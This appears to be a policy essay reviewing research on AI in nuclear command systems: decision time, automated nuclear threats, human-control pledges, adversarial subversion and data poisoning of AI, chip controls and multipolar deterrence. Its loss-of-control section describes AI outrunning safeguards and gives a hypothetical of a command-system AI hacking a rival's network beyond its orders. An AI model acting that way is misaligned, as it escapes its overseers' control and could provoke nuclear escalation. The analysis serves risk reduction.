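AI could give leaders more time to decide by speeding up the work that comes before the decision. Suppose missiles are 25 minutes away and officers need eight minutes to assess the warning and brief the president. Software that cut this to three minutes would give the president five more minutes to think. The benefit would disappear if commanders launched sooner instead, or if AI helped the enemy build weapons that arrived faster.

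In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball expects AI-enabled warfare to leave less time for judgement overall. He also fears that commanders under pressure will consider only the options an algorithm lists. A leader could then reject the option the AI recommends and still choose badly, because the list left out a better one.

Zhao told Jacobs that military planners would have a stronger incentive to rely on AI when time was extremely short. They would also have the least time to check it. Payne found that deadlines made GPT-5.2 more violent, but a deadline in his simulation was the last turn of a game, and the models had as long to reason as before. His finding is therefore weak evidence that AI advice gets worse when time is short and people depend on it more.

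### Threats that a machine would carry out

The first half of conclusion 3, that AI will advise leaders rather than launch weapons itself, assumes that governments want to keep launch decisions for themselves. Geist and Lohn thought Cold War leaders guarded this power jealously. They added that automatic retaliation was not a logical way to solve problems such as forcing an enemy to act against its will.

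In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report evidence that automation might help make nuclear threats credible. They surveyed British MPs and members of the public about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries, including Britain, if they come to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down.

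Under mutual assured destruction, a Russian leader who threatened Britain with a nuclear attack would have good reason not to carry it out, because Britain could retaliate with its own nuclear weapons. The norm against using nuclear weapons is another reason for restraint. Handing the decision to a machine would remove the leader's chance to reconsider. The Soviet Union built Perimetr to guarantee retaliation if its leaders were dead, but a government that had started a war could use a similar system to deter other countries from intervening.

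A survey cannot show that the threat would work, because the respondents faced no danger and very few members of parliament would take part in such a decision. The scenario also stated that the threat was automated, but a real government would have to convince its enemy that the machine was in control and that nobody would switch it off. The models in Payne's simulation did not usually back down, though they were responding to one another's threats and not to those of an automated system.

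Such a machine would be very dangerous to its owner, because it would have to recognise when NATO had come to Estonia's aid and might have to classify a reconnaissance flight or a shipment of ammunition as aid or not. Still, the survey gives a government that wants to intimidate others a motive to give up human control, a motive that the early studies mostly did not consider. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American authors whom Schwartz and Horowitz cite, want the United States to build its own automated system for the more traditional purpose of deterring a nuclear attack.

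### What governments have promised

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (all but North Korea and Israel) have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a person involved in every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The promise began with a commission on AI led by Eric Schmidt, which recommended limits in 2021. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, told ChinaTalk that when he suggested a public commitment that year, people from the Defense Department thought it strange. Britain and France adopted versions of the promise later in 2022.

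American officials then spent about two years seeking something similar from China. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the White House at the time, considers it a success that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting, though he would not call it an agreement.

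The shared sentence is narrower than the American one, which also covers actions that *inform* the president. It leaves several things undefined:

- It does not say whether control means making a judgement or only giving final approval.
- It does not name the person who must have control, so a leader could apparently delegate the decision to an officer.
- It sets no limits on AI that detects an attack, summarises intelligence or writes the list of options.
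- It provides no way to check what the other side has installed, and Vaddi notes that both militaries keep this secret.

Even the broader American promise depends on what counts as a "critical" action. Depp and Scharre have pointed out that the promise also does not specify how carefully a person must examine a recommendation before passing it on.

In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome. According to Kimball, they want governments to act now, with help from frontier AI companies, against the reckless integration of frontier AI into nuclear operations. Kimball considers human control necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions and nothing holds them to account. He would like the major nuclear powers to make a formal and ideally binding commitment. They could also discuss automated "firebreaks" to stop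 a command system from carrying out AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation.

A firebreak would guard against a machine that acts without permission, but not against a president who gives permission because of bad advice. Kimball also proposes moving away from plans for immediate retaliation, which would address that danger more directly by giving the president time to check the advice.

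### Whether a human decision still protects

McGuire told ChinaTalk that calls for "no AI in NC3" are profoundly wrong, because AI will greatly improve early warning and has to be present throughout the command system. He thinks only the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president. Kimball doubts that this is enough, since AI may distort both the information leaders receive and the choices they consider. If a program has detected the attack, estimated its size and listed three possible responses, the president may only be able to choose among the program's conclusions.

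Their disagreement is partly about how independent the human check would be. Suppose a warning program raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If an officer examined the data separately and wrongly accepted one false alarm in ten, a false warning would reach the president about once in 10,000 nights. If the program's years of good performance had led the officer to accept 95 per cent of its alarms, a false warning would reach the president about once in 1,050 nights, almost as often as if nobody checked.

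In the same example, the independent officer can make false warnings ten times rarer even if the program is a much better judge, because the two make different mistakes. But requiring the officer's confirmation also means missing more real attacks. If the program detects 99 per cent of them and the officer confirms 90 per cent of those, about 11 per cent are missed, compared with 1 per cent for the program alone. A state whose submarines will survive can accept that risk, since it can retaliate later, but a state that expects to lose its missiles in the first attack may not think it can, and has a stronger reason to let the machine decide. The value of human control therefore depends partly on how secure a country's nuclear forces are.

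A second AI could provide some of the same protection if it made different mistakes. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly in their answers on escalation, so a president who consulted two models might see them disagree. But no pair differed significantly on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, so a second model would have added almost nothing on that question. Nobody can be sure in advance which kind of question a crisis will raise.

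Conclusion 3 still holds, but it is too narrow. Most nuclear states say they will keep the decision in human hands, although a state that wants to coerce others may see an advantage in doing otherwise. Misplaced trust is still a danger, and the experiments give new reasons for caution because the AI's advice can change with the instructions, with the country, or when the same test is repeated. The evidence that people trust machines too much still comes mainly from aircraft and air defence. The conclusion also leaves out the harm AI can do to a leader who distrusts its recommendations but depends on it for the facts and the list of options.

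Evaluators could test whether AI makes fewer errors than people at early warning, because either missiles are coming or they are not. Advice about escalation has no such correct answer to check against. Jensen and colleagues did not mark any of their options as correct, and they note that even experts can disagree starkly. A government could show that its program detects launches better than its officers do, but it would have much more trouble showing that the program's advice on when to back down is better than a president's judgment.

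## Earlier conclusions that have been little re-examined

Recent authors have argued at length about whether AI could find hidden weapons, provoke a war over a data centre or mislead a president. They have given less attention to three other conclusions from the early studies: that adversaries can subvert AI (conclusion 4), that AI can also increase stability (conclusion 6) and that arms control can hardly restrain AI itself (conclusion 7). The same is true of two further judgements from 2018, that nuclear rivalry now involves many states and that malevolent AI was not the real worry.

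### Tricking a more capable AI

In 2018 Geist and Lohn described three ways to subvert an AI. An enemy could hack the computer and alter the data going in or the answer on the screen. It could corrupt the training data, through an insider or by planting errors in public sources. Or it could manipulate what the system observed, without touching the computer.

Some of these methods require no access to the computer. A state could, for example, fly bombers towards a rival's border every autumn until the rival's software learned to treat the flights as routine, and then use the same flights to start a war. Geist and Lohn expected such threats to last, since methods of protecting a program from corrupted data were at an early stage. They conceded that a nuclear system might be harder to fool than an image classifier, because the enemy might not know what information the system used or what conclusions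 it could reach.

General AI would help more against some of these methods than others. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that a large project could set so many AIs to fixing software bugs that even a well-resourced state would struggle to hack the project. Similar AIs could search training data for planted errors. They would help less against the bombers, because the flights were real and the sensors recorded them correctly. The deception is about what the flights mean, and a more intelligent machine would still have to infer that from limited evidence.

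Real data on nuclear war would also remain scarce, although testers can simulate any number of attacks. They would need about 300 simulated attacks without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that a warning system misses no more than one attack in a hundred. But the result would apply only to attacks like the simulated ones, and an enemy would look for one that the testers had not imagined.

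Writers on superintelligence tend to pass over the earlier argument that an adversary could deceive an AI. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might pinpoint every mobile launcher, but they do not consider whether the launchers' owners could mislead it. Yet when they propose sabotage, they assume that spies could secretly poison the data of the most advanced AI project in the world. Both claims could be true if a superintelligence were easy to damage during training and hard to deceive afterwards, but that needs an argument. They also list Geist's "fog of war machine" among possible superweapons, although he thought it might help deterrence survive.

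The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues gives some indirect evidence for Conclusion 4, since adding a few sentences made three of its eight models recommend nuclear options more often. The researchers were not trying to fool the models, and an enemy who searched for the most effective wording might have a larger effect. The conclusion therefore still looks right for current language models, although the benchmark did not test an attack on a working command system. A general AI that compared many independent sources might be much harder to trick, but neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor *Against racing to AGI* gives evidence on whether it would be.

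### Warning, verification and a shared adviser

Geist and Lohn hoped that more reliable early warning would make retaliation for an imaginary attack less likely. But better warning can also encourage states to plan to launch on warning, which makes the remaining false alarms more dangerous. In its 2026 assessment of nuclear forces, SIPRI pointed to China's growing investment in early-warning satellites and other equipment for launching on warning, according to The New Indian Express' *First N-strike was the fear. Misreading is the new one*. American assessments suggest that the satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch. If better software cut a country's false alarms from one every ten years to one every hundred, but also persuaded its leaders to fire on warning when they would previously have waited, each remaining false alarm could start a nuclear war.

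Researchers have since done more on treaty verification, though mostly for a different purpose. RAND's participants were thinking of nuclear treaties, while Hendrycks and colleagues propose using AI to inspect AI projects. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments. *Against racing to AGI* adds that inspectors must be able to confirm compliance without learning secrets, and treats this as a central research problem. Warhead inspections face the same difficulty, but both works are concerned with data centres.

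There are also fewer nuclear treaties left to verify. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless argues that concern about AI has produced some momentum for cooperation, and that governments might agree on how to use AI in nuclear forces even when they cannot agree on how many missiles to have. Companies developed much of the technology, so some of its standards and testing methods are already public. An agreement could refer to them without exposing a classified programme.

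One proposal from 2018 was to share an AI adviser's algorithm with a rival. Language models have made part of this easy, since rivals can already question the same commercial model. But access to the model would reveal less than Geist and Lohn hoped, because a government would also have to share the secret documents and instructions that shape the advice. Even then, a rival could not be sure what the model would recommend next, since the models that Jensen and colleagues tested often changed their answers when asked again. It could learn only how often a model recommends a nuclear threat in given circumstances.

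Conclusion 6 is still mostly a list of plausible benefits. *Against racing to AGI* discusses whether AI might improve military decisions only in a single footnote. Geist and Lohn said their larger hopes depended on all sides having equivalent intelligence, because otherwise the weaker side would feel unacceptably vulnerable and grow more suspicious. That condition would be harder to meet if only one country had general AI.

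### Controlling chips

The AI researchers at RAND's workshops who thought AI might be controllable considered three things a government could try to restrict: data, skilled people and computing hardware. They expected the shortage of skilled people to pass and simulations to make data less important, which left hardware as the likely limit.

Hendrycks and colleagues make this minority view a central part of their strategy. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, since both are difficult to produce and the quantity a project has largely determines what it can achieve. They cite analyses that found a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power used on a model and its performance in standard tests. Their controls would include:

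- **Licences.** Sellers would have to identify the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer.
- **Inspections.** Officials would compare the chips in a data centre with its declared inventory, with help from cameras that reveal tampering.
- **Location checks.** A chip would time signals from several known places and shut down if it was in the wrong country.
- **Limits on use.** Chips would need regular authorisation and would connect only to approved chips, so that smugglers could not easily combine them into a large computer.

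The location check relies on the speed of light. If a signal goes from a landmark to a chip and back in two thousandths of a second, the chip can be at most 300 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such measures to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, though not to be perfect.

This revises conclusion 7 less than it first appears to. The controls are aimed mainly at terrorists and small pariah states, although one example concerns chips smuggled to China. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt among the major powers, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and no country could verify that the others had stopped. On that point they agree with the sceptics of 2017.

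Chip controls also suit frontier AI better than the specialised systems that worried early researchers. Developers train frontier models on huge numbers of chips, most of them in large data centres. A program that picks out launchers in satellite images could need far fewer, and a major nuclear power could easily obtain those chips. Participants in San Francisco had suggested monitoring the sensors that such a program depends on, even if nobody could control the program itself. Monitoring sensors may do more to protect mobile missiles than any restriction on chips.

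Even for frontier models, the controls may weaken. *Against racing to AGI* points out that better algorithms and hardware, and training spread across many sites, will eventually let developers surpass today's best models without a big data centre. If the number of chips needed halved every year, a project that needs 100,000 today would need about 3,000 in five years. But the most advanced project at any time might still need a very large site, which other countries could monitor fairly easily.

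*Against racing to AGI* recommends that major powers agree to limit themselves, but it acknowledges that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing such an agreement. It suggests starting with severe economic sanctions. Another obstacle, according to Perry World House, is that governments want to keep their options open while they are still learning what a new technology can do. The minority at RAND was right that chips would become the focus of control, but the majority's doubts about restraining the major powers still stand.

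### Nine nuclear states

Six states had nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and five of them regarded the Soviet Union as their main enemy. According to Geist and Lohn, this made the rivalry essentially two-sided and encouraged stability. By 2018 there were nine nuclear states, and their rivalries affected one another. China saw the United States, Russia and India as potential adversaries, while India competed with both China and Pakistan. Geist and Lohn thought theorists still had much work to do to explain what stability meant in such a world.

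The same nine states had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to the SIPRI figures in The New Indian Express. China's stockpile had grown from about 500 to 620 in two years, and China's military rise increasingly drives India's development of new weapons. Pakistan has to take India's new weapons into account. In May 2025 it fought India for several days, and Indian airstrikes hit deep inside Pakistan. An American AI that seemed able to find Chinese launchers could therefore set off an arms race that reached Pakistan, even if the United States did not intend it.

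Ankit Panda explains in La Nación's *Por qué el mundo entró en una "tercera era nuclear"* that three-sided deterrence need not be unstable. If the United States, Russia and China cared only about being able to retaliate, the balance could hold. But the United States has also wanted to be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, so that its allies would believe it was willing to fight a nuclear war for them. If Russia and China each had 100 silos and the United States wanted two warheads for each silo, it would need 400 warheads, and Russia could not be sure that the 200 meant for China would never be used against Russia.

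In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Paul Bracken (2026), an emeritus professor at Yale, expects the next 15 years to become more dangerous regardless of any one country's policy. This is partly because nuclear weapons are now deeply embedded in the strategies of second- and third-tier countries as well as the superpowers. Advanced technology is also spreading to countries that once had little access to it. He believes no technical advantage lasts very long, because rivals copy it or find a counter. If he is right, one country is unlikely to keep the long lead in AI that a disarming attack would require, but more countries will acquire tools that threaten their neighbours.

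Bracken defines AI broadly, as computers doing tasks that would typically require human intelligence, so his argument does not depend on AGI. His main example is tracking mobile targets, including submarines, missiles, aircraft carriers and groups of leaders. He compares this with American car insurers, which use phone apps to record where customers drive and how fast they accelerate, and can tell from the data whether a parent or a teenager is driving. The comparison shows how much software can infer from ordinary data, but it is weak evidence that anyone can reliably track missiles, because drivers install the app in exchange for a discount, while missile crews try to avoid detection.

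Bracken's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a study for the American think tank FPRI, reported that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile missiles. A state can offset a rival's better tracking by building more nuclear weapons, which gives the others more to track. The study also warned that mobile missiles would make crises more dangerous in ways that researchers had mostly not studied. Defense.info's *The Second Nuclear Age Arrives*, a commentary on Bracken's ideas, suggests that managing a crisis among several nuclear powers may be the most dangerous problem. The United States and the Soviet Union gradually developed ways to manage crises with each other, but among several powers, a message that reassures one rival may alarm another.

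Work on AGI often leaves out the complications of having more than two nuclear powers. In Pimpale's scenario for a disarming strike, an attacker faces a single defender. If the United States disarmed China, Russia would still have its whole arsenal and good reason to think it was next. Tan's model of the race to AGI also has only two states. Hendrycks and colleagues call their plan the "Multipolar Strategy" and expect any rival to sabotage a project it considers too dangerous, but they mostly discuss the United States and China.

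*Against racing to AGI* presents its argument as a game between two states. In the final version, each state gets 5 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but if they are taken literally, a state should hold back when it thinks there is a more than one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same.

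Restraint is harder with more players. If a single racing state removes the benefit of restraint for everyone, and each state decides independently, a state with two rivals should hold back only if each rival is at least 58 per cent likely to do the same. With eight rivals, the threshold rises to 87 per cent. Eight is an extreme case, because few of the nine nuclear states could build AGI. The two-player game also omits the possibility that the rest react to the race with their nuclear forces.

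### Loss of control

The experts at RAND's workshops dismissed the "Hollywood nightmare" of malevolent AIs using nuclear weapons to destroy humanity. Later security researchers take loss of control seriously without assuming malice. Hendrycks and colleagues rank it alongside rival states and terrorists as a threat to national security. Control might be lost because people come to depend on AI too much to switch it off, because somebody deliberately releases a dangerous system, or because automated AI research outruns its safeguards. Even without malice, an AI inside a nuclear command system could also do great damage by exceeding its orders. Suppose officers told one to keep communications open during a crisis, and it broke into a rival's network to stop the rival from jamming their signals. The rival might take this for the start of an attack, although the AI was only pursuing the goal the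 officers had set.

### How old arguments enter the AGI debate

Some claims about AGI and nuclear war come from research on much less capable systems. *Against racing to AGI*, for example, argues that a race to build AGI would make nuclear war more likely. It defines AGI as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, but some of its support comes from Horowitz's 2019 article *When Speed Kills*, which is about autonomous weapons. It also draws on Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), which is about a race to superintelligence.

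| Claim in *Against racing to AGI* | Main source | What the source is about |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons could disable command systems and nuclear weapons very quickly | Horowitz (2019) | Autonomous weapons |
| The mere impression that a rival can find hidden weapons could undermine deterrence | Geist and Lohn | AI that still makes mistakes |
| Enemies could subvert AI that helps to make military decisions | Geist and Lohn | AI that still makes mistakes |
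| Language models have worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation | Rivera and colleagues | Five language models in a simulation |
| States might start a war to stop a rival from obtaining AGI | Hendrycks and colleagues; Katzke and Futerman | Superintelligence |

Only the last claim rests mainly on work about very advanced AI. The statement that AI may make warheads, missiles and submarines much easier to find has no citation. *Against racing to AGI* connects the older research with AGI by arguing that general systems could do the intelligence work themselves or speed up the science behind specialised military AI.

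That connection is reasonable, but some of the borrowed claims apply to general AI better than others. The point about perception carries over easily, because a government may fear for its missiles whatever kind of AI it thinks its rival has. Claims about what AI can do need a new argument. *Against racing to AGI* leaves out two obstacles that Geist and Lohn described: launchers can move before a weapon arrives, and their owners may be able to fool the AI that searches for them.

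It also doubts that a small lead in AI would let one country dominate the others, because military strength may still depend on having large numbers of weapons. If so, AGI might threaten nuclear forces more slowly than the paper's section on nuclear risk implies. The paper's strongest argument about nuclear risk is that an AI race would leave governments less time to calm a crisis or negotiate limits, and would make them less willing to cooperate. This argument does apply to general AI, and it would hold even if every submarine stayed hidden.
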